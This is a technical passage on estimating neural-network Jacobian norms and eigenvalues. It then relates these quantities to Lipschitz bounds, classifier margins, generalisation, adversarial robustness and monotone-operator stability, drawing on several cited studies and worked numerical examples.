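In attention, the output at one token can depend on the other tokens, so the Jacobian for N tokens of width D has ND rows and ND columns, and its memory grows with N². For 1,000 tokens of width 4,096, it would take up 67 TB for one layer and one text. In most language models, a token's output depends only on that token and earlier ones, which makes almost half of the entries zero, but the growth is still quadratic. The other parts of a layer, the feed-forward block and the normalisation, act on each token separately, so they need only N matrices of size D × D, or 67 GB here. Jaca, Török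 and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed those matrices exactly, a group of tokens at a time, but had to estimate the spectral norm of the attention Jacobian without building it.

### Estimating the spectral norm

The standard method is power iteration on JᵀJ. Start with a random vector v of length 1 and repeat three steps:

1. Compute u = Jv with a JVP.
2. Compute z = Jᵀu with a VJP. The current estimate of the spectral norm is √‖z‖.
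3. Replace v with z/‖z‖.

The method works because JᵀJ multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part along the direction with the largest singular value therefore grows fastest and eventually makes up almost all of v. In the worked example, which starts from v = (0, 1), the first three estimates are 1.29, 2.13 and 2.196, and the true value is 2.197.

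*Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (Hen, Tirer and colleagues, 2025) used 15 iterations on a denoiser for 256 × 256 images, which takes 30 products. Jaca and colleagues used 50 iterations and took ‖Jv‖ as the estimate instead of √‖z‖. Both estimates are valid, but for the same v, ‖Jv‖ is never larger than √‖z‖. At the first iteration in the example, ‖Jv‖ is 1.01 and √‖z‖ is 1.29.

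Apart from rounding errors, neither estimate can exceed the true norm, because JᵀJ can't stretch a vector by a factor of more than the largest squared singular value. Stopping too early therefore underestimates the norm, by an amount that depends on the other singular values. Suppose that J has 196,608 singular values, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.9. A random starting vector typically has only about 1/196,608 of its squared length along the top direction. The estimate is 0.900 after 15 iterations, 0.955 after 30 and 0.999 after 40. Because it hardly moves over the first 15 iterations, it would probably seem to have converged. Restarting from another random vector wouldn't help much, because almost all of them behave in the same way.

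### Estimating the smallest eigenvalue of S

To multiply by S, one computes a JVP and a VJP with the same vector and averages them:

Sv = (Jv + Jᵀv)/2.

Power iteration on S finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be either the largest or the smallest eigenvalue. To find the smallest, one chooses a number μ at least as large as every eigenvalue of S and applies power iteration to μI − S. For each eigenvalue λ of S, this matrix has an eigenvalue μ − λ. These are all nonnegative, and the largest corresponds to the smallest λ. If v is the final unit vector from the iteration, vᵀSv estimates the smallest eigenvalue of S.

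Hen and colleagues set μ to their estimate of the spectral norm of J plus 0.1. This is a safe choice because S is the average of J and Jᵀ, which have the same spectral norm, so no eigenvalue of S can exceed that norm. Underestimating the norm does little harm, since the method works if μ is above the midpoint between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. They ran 30 iterations, which took 60 products. Computing vᵀSv at the end takes only one more product, because it equals vᵀJv.

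In *Learning Truly Monotone Operators with Applications to Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Belkouchi, Pesquet and colleagues (2024) chose the shift by first running power iteration on the unshifted symmetric matrix. They also used a method for computing JVPs in software that provides only VJPs. For a fixed input, Jᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating it with respect to u in a second backward pass gives a JVP.

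For any v of length 1, vᵀSv is at least the smallest eigenvalue of S, so an unconverged estimate is too high. The shift can make this error large. Suppose that S has one eigenvalue of 1, one of −0.1 and 196,606 of 0, and that the shift μ is 1.1. Each iteration multiplies the component of v along the eigenvector for −0.1 by 1.2 and nearly everything else by 1.1. After 30 iterations from a typical random start, the estimate is about −0.0001. It gets halfway to the true value after about 70 iterations and reaches −0.097 after about 90. A shift of 0.5 would be about twice as fast, but choosing it safely requires knowing the range of eigenvalues beforehand.

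A negative estimate still proves that S has a negative eigenvalue, provided its magnitude exceeds the rounding error. Hen and colleagues found negative values in a trained denoiser. That finding holds even if 30 iterations were too few, but the estimated size of the violation may then be inaccurate. A positive estimate doesn't show that all the eigenvalues of S are positive.

The logarithmic norm is the largest eigenvalue of S and can be estimated by power iteration on μI + S. An estimate that has not converged is too low, so it can make an expanding system appear to contract.

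### Random probes

Estimating the Frobenius norm doesn't require iteration. As the first section explained, if v is random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, the average of ‖Jv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm. One draws M such vectors, called probes, computes a JVP for each and averages the squared lengths. For a classifier, it is usually easier to draw random vectors in the output space and use VJPs.

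The same probes can measure how far J is from being symmetric. Hen and colleagues computed both Jv and Jᵀv for each of 10 probes of length 1. They then divided the sum of ‖Jv − Jᵀv‖² by the sum of ‖Jv‖² and took the square root, which estimates the relative asymmetry

‖J − Jᵀ‖/‖J‖ (in Frobenius norms).

Probes of length 1 make both sums too small by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Since J − Jᵀ = 2A, the ratio runs from 0 for a symmetric matrix to 2 for an antisymmetric one. Halving and squaring it gives the antisymmetric share from the previous section. For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), whose share was 49%, the relative asymmetry is 1.40.

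Probe estimates have a random error that falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of probes, as Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) show in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. The error also depends on J. With Gaussian probes, the typical relative error of the squared norm is √(2/(Mr)), where r = (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ and the σᵢ are the singular values of J. With ten probes, the error is about 45% if one direction dominates (r ≈ 1) and about 1.4% if a thousand directions contribute equally (r = 1000).

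These are the products that Hen and colleagues' settings require for one noisy image:

| Quantity | Method | Products with J or Jᵀ | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 15 iterations on JᵀJ | 30 | Too low |
| Smallest eigenvalue of S | 30 iterations on μI − S | 61 | Too high |
| Relative asymmetry | 10 probes | 20 | Either |

The total is 111 products, compared with 196,608 for the full matrix. At a tenth of a second each, they take 11 seconds instead of five and a half hours, and each additional vector takes under 1 MB of memory. Hen and colleagues used 50 images at each noise level, or about 5,550 products per level. They built the full Jacobian for a synthetic problem with only 256 dimensions. A problem that small is also useful for testing the estimators, because the exact answers are available.

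### Finite differences and block iteration

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, used only forward passes. They approximated Jv by

(f(x + δv) − f(x))/δ.

The value f(x) needs computing only once per input, so each further product costs one forward pass and no automatic differentiation.

With a finite δ, this quotient is the average of J(x + sv)v as s goes from 0 to δ, not exactly Jv. The first section's table showed that for the tanh network the difference is small for a step of 0.1 but large for a step of 1. Graikos and colleagues used δ = 1 with v of length 1. A step of that size is less drastic for their denoisers, which work on compressed images of 4,096 numbers, where unit-strength noise has a length of about 64. The error still depends on how quickly J changes along the step.

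Reducing δ makes a finite difference more accurate until rounding errors dominate. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. When Jaca and colleagues perturbed a language model's input, the perturbation in the middle layers shrank in proportion to the initial one until it reached a floor of about 0.0005. Below that floor, a finite difference would consist mainly of rounding errors divided by a small δ.

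Graikos and colleagues used block iteration to find several leading directions at once. They started with ten random vectors and used QR factorisation to make them perpendicular and of length 1. They then multiplied each vector by J, made the results perpendicular again, and repeated this ten times. Without the QR step, all ten vectors would drift towards the same leading direction. They used the lengths ‖Jv‖ of the final products as estimates of the eigenvalues.

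This takes about 100 forward passes per image, and the ten in each iteration can run in parallel. The full Jacobian of these denoisers would fill only 67 MB, but building it would take 4,096 products. Even at 100 passes per image, testing 100 images at each of 19 noise levels takes about 190,000 forward passes per model. To check their results, they doubled both the number of vectors and the number of iterations. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the values fell, a drop they attribute to the rapid decay of the eigenvalues. Because both settings changed together, this check doesn't show whether ten iterations were enough for the leading eigenvalues.

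A more basic limitation is that finite differences give Jv but not Jᵀv. Graikos and colleagues therefore iterated with J itself and treated it as symmetric, as an ideal denoiser's Jacobian would be. If J is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so iterating with J still gives the singular values. For other matrices, the singular values and absolute eigenvalues can differ greatly. For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), ten iterations with a single vector starting from (0, 1) estimate the spectral norm as 1.10, when it is 10.1. Hen and colleagues' asymmetry estimate would test the symmetry assumption with 20 extra products per image.

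### From sampled inputs to a guarantee

All of these estimates describe J at one input. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, and it equals the supremum of the spectral norm of J over all inputs. A norm measured at sampled inputs is therefore a lower bound on L. This applies to the estimate by Hen and colleagues, which they describe as "an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the denoiser". Power iteration can underestimate the norm at each input, and the sample can miss the inputs where the norm is largest. More images and more iterations can only raise the estimate, which remains a lower bound.

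*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute L exactly for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is hard even for a simple ReLU network. Let f(x) be the sum of ReLU(aᵣᵀx) over n hidden units with weight vectors a₁, …, aₙ. Its gradient at x is the sum of those aᵣ for which aᵣᵀx is positive. L is then the length of the longest vector obtained by adding some of the aᵣ, and there are 2ⁿ subsets to choose from. This network is convex, which makes many other problems easier, but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is still NP-complete.

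Computing L can be impractical even for networks with few inputs. One can always enumerate the regions in which a ReLU network is linear and take the largest Jacobian norm, but a single hidden layer of 100 units with ten inputs can have about 19 trillion regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this brute-force method is essentially optimal in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are. With three or more layers, even approximating L within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Some cases are easier. For example, they show that L can be computed in polynomial time for convex ReLU networks when lengths are sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean lengths.

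These results don't rule out upper bounds, because an upper bound can be loose. The one that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which needs one power iteration per layer. Virmaux and Scaman extended it to any function that software can differentiate automatically. Their refinement, SeqLip, accounts for how the singular directions of neighbouring layers line up and was up to eight times tighter. The bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were still extremely large, and Virmaux and Scaman couldn't tell whether the true Lipschitz constant was large too.

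LipSDP, a method from 2019, usually gives much tighter bounds. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it assumes only that the slope of each activation function stays between two limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. It finds the smallest t for which a matrix built from the weights, t and some adjustable multipliers has no positive eigenvalues, and √t is a guaranteed bound on L. The matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit, so the method needs a lot of computation for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes methods that construct good multipliers directly instead of searching for the best ones. The resulting bounds are somewhat looser but still guaranteed, because any multipliers that satisfy the eigenvalue condition give a valid bound. One such method, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly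 as tight as LipSDP's, and the memory and running time of a faster version barely depend on depth.

A guarantee can also cover only the neighbourhood of a given input. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes methods that track the range of values each neuron can take in that neighbourhood and use those ranges to bound the sensitivity. Mixed-integer programming can compute exact local constants, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this works only for small networks. Jaca and colleagues point out that earlier work showed self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded, so any guarantee for a transformer has to restrict the inputs first.

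### What does it cost to penalise these quantities in training?

One can make J smaller by adding a multiple of its squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖², to the training loss. Training then requires the gradient of this penalty with respect to the weights. Because J is a derivative, computing that gradient means backpropagating through a backward pass and storing the intermediate values of both the forward and backward passes.

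For a classifier, computing the exact Jacobian penalty takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with that many categories. Hoffman and colleagues instead used one random probe per image. Training a small digit classifier this way took about 1.3 times as long as training without the penalty, and the largest slowdown they observed was about twofold. A single probe gives a noisy estimate for one image, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100. The networks had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as those trained with the exact penalty.

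Graikos and colleagues avoided second derivatives by training the denoiser on a perturbed input as well. Let r be the denoiser's error on the original input. On the input x + δv, the error is about r + δJv. If the entries of v are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

‖r‖² + δ²‖J‖²,

so ordinary training on the perturbed input already penalises the Frobenius norm. The price is a second forward pass and its backward pass. In another version, designed to increase the leading eigenvalues, v points along the denoiser's own error. The second pass then can't start until the first has finished, which they say slows training considerably.

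Penalising an eigenvalue of S is more expensive, because each training step needs its own power iteration. Differentiating through 30 iterations would mean storing the intermediate values of 60 products. Belkouchi and colleagues switched off gradient tracking during the iterations and switched it on only to compute vᵀSv at the end, with v held fixed. If v has converged to an eigenvector with a simple eigenvalue λ, this gives the exact gradient. A small change dS in S changes λ by

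dλ = vᵀ(dS)v + 2λvᵀdv,

and the last term is zero because v keeps its length of 1.

They also computed the penalty for only one randomly chosen image per batch, and found that this worked about as well as using the whole batch. The image was a random blend of a clean training image and its degraded version. Because the penalty is computed only on a sample of these blends, S may still have a negative eigenvalue at other inputs even if the penalty falls to zero on the whole sample.

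## How is Jacobian sensitivity related to a classifier's margin?

The Jacobian J at an input gives an estimate of the classification margin, which is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. A bound on the size of J throughout a neighbourhood of the input guarantees a minimum margin. The symmetric part S isn't used in either case, because only square matrices have a symmetric part and a classifier's Jacobian is rectangular.

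### Estimating the distance to a class boundary

Suppose that a classifier gives its top class a the score f_a(x) and a rival class b the lower score f_b(x). The logit gap is g(x) = f_a(x) − f_b(x), and the rival overtakes the top class where g reaches zero. The gradient of g, which we can call w, is row a of J minus row b. For a small step δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + w·δ.

Of all the steps of a given length, the one pointing directly against w lowers the gap most, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. The linear approximation therefore reaches zero at a distance of

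d = g(x)/‖w‖.

If the gap is 2 and w has length 4, then d = 0.5. With more than two classes, one computes d for every other class and takes the smallest value. The class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the smallest d. In this example, a third class with a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of length 10 would have d = 0.3.

A large J doesn't have to mean a small distance, because w contains only the difference between two rows. Suppose the two classes have gradients (10, 2) and (10, −2). The spectral norm of J is 14.1, but most of that comes from the shared 10, which raises or lowers both scores together. The difference w is (0, 4), so with a gap of 2 the distance is still 0.5. Knowing only the spectral norm, we could say that ‖w‖ is at most √2 times that norm, because w is Jᵀ times a vector with entries 1 and −1, which has length √2. This gives a distance of only 0.1. (Multiplying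 all the scores by a constant also changes J without changing d.)

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The estimate uses the gradient at x, but the gradient can change on the way to the boundary. For the small tanh network from the first section, the estimate is 81% too large at x = (0.5, 0.5). The scores there are 1.52 and 0, and the gap between them is 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) everywhere. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, at a distance of 0.71, while w has length 1.19 at x, which gives d = 1.52/1.19 = 1.28. The tanh unit is partly saturated at x and becomes steeper towards the boundary, so the gap closes sooner than it would if the gradient stayed constant.

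To get a guarantee, suppose that ‖w‖ is at most L everywhere within a distance r of x. Along any straight path from x, the gap then falls by at most L per unit of distance, so the rival can't overtake the top class within a distance of

min(r, g(x)/L).

The minimum is needed because L limits the gradient only up to distance r. In the example with a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 4, an L of 8 within a radius of 1 guarantees a distance of 0.25. A limit on how fast w changes also gives a guaranteed distance. If w changes by at most 8 per unit of distance, the gap at distance t is at least 2 − 4t − 4t², which stays positive up to about t = 0.37.

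For the tanh network, ‖w‖ never exceeds 2.83, which guarantees a distance of 0.54. Cruder limits on J are also valid, but guarantee less:

| Method, for the tanh network at (0.5, 0.5) | Distance |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate from J at the input | 1.28 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.71 |
| Guarantee from the largest ‖w‖ at any input | 0.54 |
| Guarantee from the largest spectral norm of J at any input | 0.33 |
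| Guarantee from the product of the weight matrices' Frobenius norms | 0.22 |

For a large network, the Lipschitz bounds in the previous section can be used as L. An adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction, can give an upper bound on the margin. If it finds a misclassified point at distance t, the margin is at most t. A failed attack gives no such bound, because the search may have missed a misclassified point nearby.

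### The margin and generalisation error

A classifier's generalisation error is the difference between its error rates on new data and on the training data. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, by Sokolić and colleagues, uses the Jacobian J to bound the margin, then uses the margin to bound the generalisation error.

For a correctly classified training example, the margin is at least the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any other class's score, divided by √2 times the largest spectral norm of J within the margin. This bound can't be computed directly because the margin appears on both sides. Sokolić and colleagues therefore also give looser bounds, which use the largest spectral norm of J over the convex hull of the input space (the space and all the points between its members), the product of the layers' spectral norms, or the product of their Frobenius norms. The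 Frobenius bound can be extremely loose. For four 784 × 784 weight matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1, but the product of the Frobenius norms is about 615,000.

The published formula multiplies the gap by √2 instead of dividing by it, so its lower bound on the margin is twice as large as the proof supports. For example, a linear classifier with scores x/√2 and −x/√2 has a Jacobian with spectral norm 1 and a boundary at x = 0. At x = 1, the gap between the scores is √2 and the true margin is 1. The published formula gives a lower bound of 2, while dividing by √2 gives 1.

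For the second step, suppose the classifier gets every training example right with a margin above γ. Divide the input space into cells in which no two points are more than γ apart. A new input that shares both its cell and its true class with a training example must then get the right prediction. Errors can occur only in combinations of cell and class that the training set missed, and with m training examples, few of the common combinations are missing if m is much larger than their number. The resulting bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − p, is

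generalisation error ≤ √(log 2 · N · 2^(k+1) · (C/γ)^k / m) + √(2 log(1/p)/m),

where N is the number of classes.

The bound assumes that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, and that the inputs lie on a regular k-dimensional surface, which (C/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ can cover. C is therefore roughly the radius of the data. The network's depth and width affect the bound only through γ. An earlier bound that Sokolić and colleagues discuss doubles with every added layer, even if the product of the Frobenius norms stays the same.

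The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate in practice. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and k = 10, the first term is 0.53 if the margin equals C and 17 if the margin is half of C, although generalisation error cannot exceed 1. The bound still gives a reason to expect that a small J near the training data, combined with large gaps, helps a network generalise.

Sokolić and colleagues also tested whether J matters mainly near the training data. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, with the rows of each weight matrix scaled to length 1. Deeper networks were more accurate on the test set. The largest spectral norm of J over the training images fell with depth, as the version of the bound based on nearby inputs would suggest. It rose over the test images, so the version that covers the whole input space wrongly predicts that deeper networks generalise worse.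 The results agree only approximately with the nearby-input version, because they measured J at the training images and not throughout the neighbourhoods around them.

### Correlations across trained networks

Novak and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2018. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The networks had up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the training data, they kept only the 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over the test images. Networks with a lower average had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

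They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. The norm fell and generalisation improved when they used correct labels instead of random ones, data augmentation (training on shifted and flipped copies of the images), ReLU units instead of units that flatten out at both ends, or small batches instead of the whole dataset. These comparisons control for the other settings, but they don't isolate the effect of J. Random labels, for example, would ruin test accuracy whatever they did to J.

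The MNIST experiment described in the first section, which found that the Jacobian norm fell near training images, also compared ellipses through three images of the same digit with ellipses through three different digits. Averaged over 128 training runs, the norm was smaller between images of the same digit. This fits the idea that networks are most stable on inputs resembling their training data, because blends of two 4s look more like real digits than blends of a 4 and a 9. It also means that comparisons between networks depend on where one measures the norm.

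The relationship is weaker for individual test images. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss for 1,000 test images from each dataset, using five networks per dataset. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

The reason is that the function that turns scores into probabilities, called softmax, flattens out when one class is far ahead. With two classes, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and its gradient is

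p(1 − p)w.

For a gap of 2 and a w of length 4, p(1 − p)w has length 0.42. For a gap of 10 and a w of length 40, it has length 0.0018, even though the estimated distance to the boundary is shorter, 0.25 instead of 0.5. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for a probability of 0.999 as for one of 0.001, so it is equally small for a confident mistake and a confident correct answer. With more classes, Novak and colleagues derive a similar approximation for the row of J that belongs to the true class, assuming that the gradients of the raw scores all have about the same length. A low norm of the probability Jacobian therefore partly reflects confidence, and only partly distance from a boundary.

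Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, measured the raw scores instead. They added random noise to test images and computed the variance of the resulting change in the average score. For convolutional networks of several designs and many widths, trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss. For a narrower set of four standard designs, with test accuracies of up to 87%, they compared four measures:

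| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Response to noise, raw scores | 0.65 |
| Jacobian norm, raw scores | 0.41 |
| Response to noise, probabilities | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.12 |

The last of these is Novak and colleagues' measure. It did much worse here than one would expect from its success across thousands of fully connected networks. In Novak and colleagues' networks, the probabilities had worked better than the raw scores. The two studies used different kinds of networks and different outcomes, the accuracy gap in one and the test loss in the other, so neither the probabilities nor the raw scores are clearly better in general.

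The margin can't directly explain the 0.97 correlation. To first order, the change in the average score depends on the average of J's rows, while the change in the margin depends on their differences. For example, the gradients (10, 2) and (10, −2) average to (10, 0). Moving the input in that direction changes both scores equally, so it can't change the predicted class. Forouzesh and colleagues propose a different explanation. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, most of its test loss comes from how much its outputs vary between training runs. In a simplified model with random weights, that variation and the response to noise both grow with the same product of weight sizes, which would make the weights a common cause of both. In networks without regularisation whose initial weights came from a standard normal distribution, the response to noise before training, when the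 networks had not yet learned any useful boundaries, also tracked the test loss after training. Forouzesh and colleagues state that their correlation doesn't imply causation.

### What happens when training makes J smaller?

To test for causation, one can change J deliberately and keep everything else about the training the same. Hoffman and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding the squared Frobenius norm of the raw scores' Jacobian to the training loss (the previous section covers the cost of computing it). They compared this penalty with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. These are the results for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

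| Training | MNIST: norm of J | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: norm of J | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 32.9 | 98.9% | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 4.0 | 75.4% |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1% | 5.2 | 78.6% |

On MNIST, the penalty made J about 30 times smaller with no clear effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it made J about 29 times smaller and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 but also the largest J, and adding the other two methods to it lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. So networks with a smaller J don't always generalise better, even when they have the same design and training data.

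The evidence on robustness is stronger. On MNIST, the penalised networks withstood random noise better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout, and withstood two attacks better than networks trained on adversarially altered images. One attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss. The other, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the nearest misclassified image and came closer to the true boundary. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but results against projected gradient descent were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training.

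Increasing the weight of the penalty generally made the networks more robust and less accurate on clean images. Hoffman and colleagues report that they could typically double the distance an attack needed without losing much accuracy. The penalty was the only difference between the networks they compared, so it caused the extra robustness. But the size of the fall in J doesn't measure the gain in robustness, because a network can lower J partly by shrinking all its scores, which also shrinks the logit gaps and leaves the boundaries where they were.

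On ImageNet, with one training run per setting, the penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network was already robust to noise. The linear approximation supports this, because in it only the component of a perturbation along w changes the gap. An attack can lie entirely along w, while random noise is spread over all 150,528 input coordinates, so noise has to be about 390 times as long as the attack to have the same typical effect.

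Sokolić and colleagues had used a Jacobian penalty earlier, and in their experiments it raised accuracy. Their gains were largest with little training data:

| Data and network | Training images | Accuracy without Jacobian penalty | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional (compared with weight decay) | 1,000 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional (compared with weight decay) | 50,000 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
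| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalisation | 2,500 | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalisation | 50,000 | 87.4% | 89.0% |

On ImageNet without data augmentation, a simplified penalty on each layer reduced training accuracy from 89.8% to 59.5% but raised test accuracy from 28.3% to 35.7%. With augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy by only 0.8 points, so augmentation already provided most of the penalty's benefit. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the penalty increased the margin.

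The penalty lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy for Hoffman and colleagues but raised it for Sokolić and colleagues, perhaps because of how strongly each group applied it. Hoffman and colleagues chose its weight on MNIST and reused it on CIFAR-10 without tuning. Sokolić and colleagues, at least in their experiments with fully connected networks, chose the weight on separate validation data. Hoffman and colleagues also penalised the raw scores, while Sokolić and colleagues penalised the probabilities. This difference probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared the two choices on 2,000 MNIST images and found somewhat better accuracy with the raw scores.

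### How steady are the gradients?

The linear estimate is more accurate if the gradient changes little between the input and the boundary. In *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, Katende (2026) studied the related question of how much a classifier's gradients change when its input changes slightly. People often explain a prediction by displaying these gradients as heat maps of the pixels that influenced it, so unstable gradients also make the explanations unreliable.

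Katende trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without a mild penalty on their singular values, then computed a distance between each network's gradient maps before and after small perturbations. The penalty reduced this distance from 220 to 51 on CIFAR-10 and from 47 to 14 on CIFAR-100. But the ratio of J's largest singular value to its median one fell only from 1.18 to 1.12 on CIFAR-10, and a measure of how evenly the singular values were spread hardly changed. For individual images, these spectral measures correlated weakly with the instability of the gradients, and on MNIST the correlations varied from one training run to another.

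Katende reports neither accuracy nor margins, so the experiments don't show whether steadier gradients moved the boundaries or reduced accuracy. Katende's index combines the largest norm of J with three measures of sensitivity to the weights, and one theorem implies that a finite index limits how fast the gradients can change. ReLU networks, which the assumptions allow, are a counterexample, because their gradients jump at the borders between linear regions. A limit on the norm of J can guarantee a margin, as shown above, but it doesn't guarantee that J itself is steady.

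### Which way do the gradients point?

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, analyse the direction of the gradients as well as their size. Near an input x, they treat the classifier as the linear function Jx + b, which is exact for a ReLU network within one linear region. The gap to a rival is then w·x + β, where β is the difference between the two classes' offsets in b. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the linearised distance:

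d = ‖x‖ cos θ + β/‖w‖,

where θ is the angle between w and x. For a given β/‖w‖, the distance is greatest when w points in the same direction as x. Suppose that x has length 1, w has length 4, β is zero and the angle is 60 degrees. The gap is 2 and the distance 0.5, as in the first example. Turning w to point along x doubles both, although w is no shorter than before.

Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training input, each row of J is a multiple of that input. They prove that such a classifier minimises the training loss when the combined size of J and b is limited at each training input. The proof requires the data to be "sparse", meaning that the classifier can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others. They also prove that this classifier has the largest possible linearised distance if β/‖w‖ stays below a fixed limit. The linearised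 distance is calculated from the local linear function, so it only estimates the actual network's margin.

Without the limit on β/‖w‖, shrinking w to zero while keeping a positive gap would make d arbitrarily large. But a zero gradient does not determine what happens beyond the current linear region, where the class might change immediately. It also leaves only the offsets to separate the classes, and weight decay keeps those small. Walker and colleagues report that forcing J to zero severely degraded performance. Minimizing the norm is therefore the wrong goal, even if only robustness matters.

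How closely real networks approach alignment depends on the data and the network's size. In Walker and colleagues' experiments on part of MNIST, more data augmentation led to less alignment, as expected if augmentation makes the data less sparse. On CIFAR-10, larger networks were more aligned than smaller ones trained on the same number of images. They also added alignment to recursive feature machines, a method for learning from tables of data, and found that the modified version was more robust to adversarial changes.

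## When does the symmetric part guarantee stability?

Some networks define their output as the solution x of an equation F(x) = 0, where F maps n numbers to n numbers. The Jacobian J of F is therefore square, and its symmetric part S can show whether a solution exists, whether it is unique, and how far a disturbance can move it.

### The monotonicity theorem

Suppose J is continuous and, for some number m > 0, all the eigenvalues of S are at least m at every x. Then F(x) = 0 has exactly one solution. If a disturbance r changes the equation to F(x) = r, the solution moves by at most ‖r‖/m.

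To prove this, take any two states x and y and let w = x − y. Along the straight line from y to x, F changes at the rate Jw, so

F(x) − F(y) = ∫₀¹ J(y + tw)w dt.

Now take the dot product of both sides with w. The antisymmetric part drops out, and wᵀSw is at least m‖w‖² at every point of the line, so

w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ m‖w‖².

The left side is at most ‖w‖ times ‖F(x) − F(y)‖. Dividing by m‖w‖ gives

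‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖/m.

If x and y both solve F(x) = 0, the right side is zero, so x = y. If F(x) = r and F(y) = 0, x and y are at most ‖r‖/m apart.

It remains to show that a solution exists. Setting y = 0 in the dot-product inequality shows that x·F(x) is positive whenever ‖x‖ is greater than ‖F(0)‖/m, so F points outwards everywhere on a large enough sphere of radius R. If F had no zero inside that sphere, the map x → −R F(x)/‖F(x)‖ would be continuous and would send the ball to its own surface. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point. That point would be on the sphere, and F would point inwards there, which contradicts F pointing outwards everywhere on the sphere.

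The theorem doesn't restrict the antisymmetric part. Functions that satisfy the dot-product inequality are called strongly monotone, and Belkouchi and colleagues prove that a function is strongly monotone exactly when the condition on S holds. Under the same condition, if a state follows dx/dt = −F(x), the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian of −F is at most −m everywhere, so any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least m and all of them converge to the solution.

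The condition must hold at every x. The function F(x) = x + sin(2πx)/π has a slope of 3 at every whole number, but F(x) = 0.5 has three solutions, near 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because the slope is −1 at 0.5. The same m must also work at every x. The slope of eˣ is always positive, but it gets arbitrarily close to zero, and eˣ = 0 has no solution.

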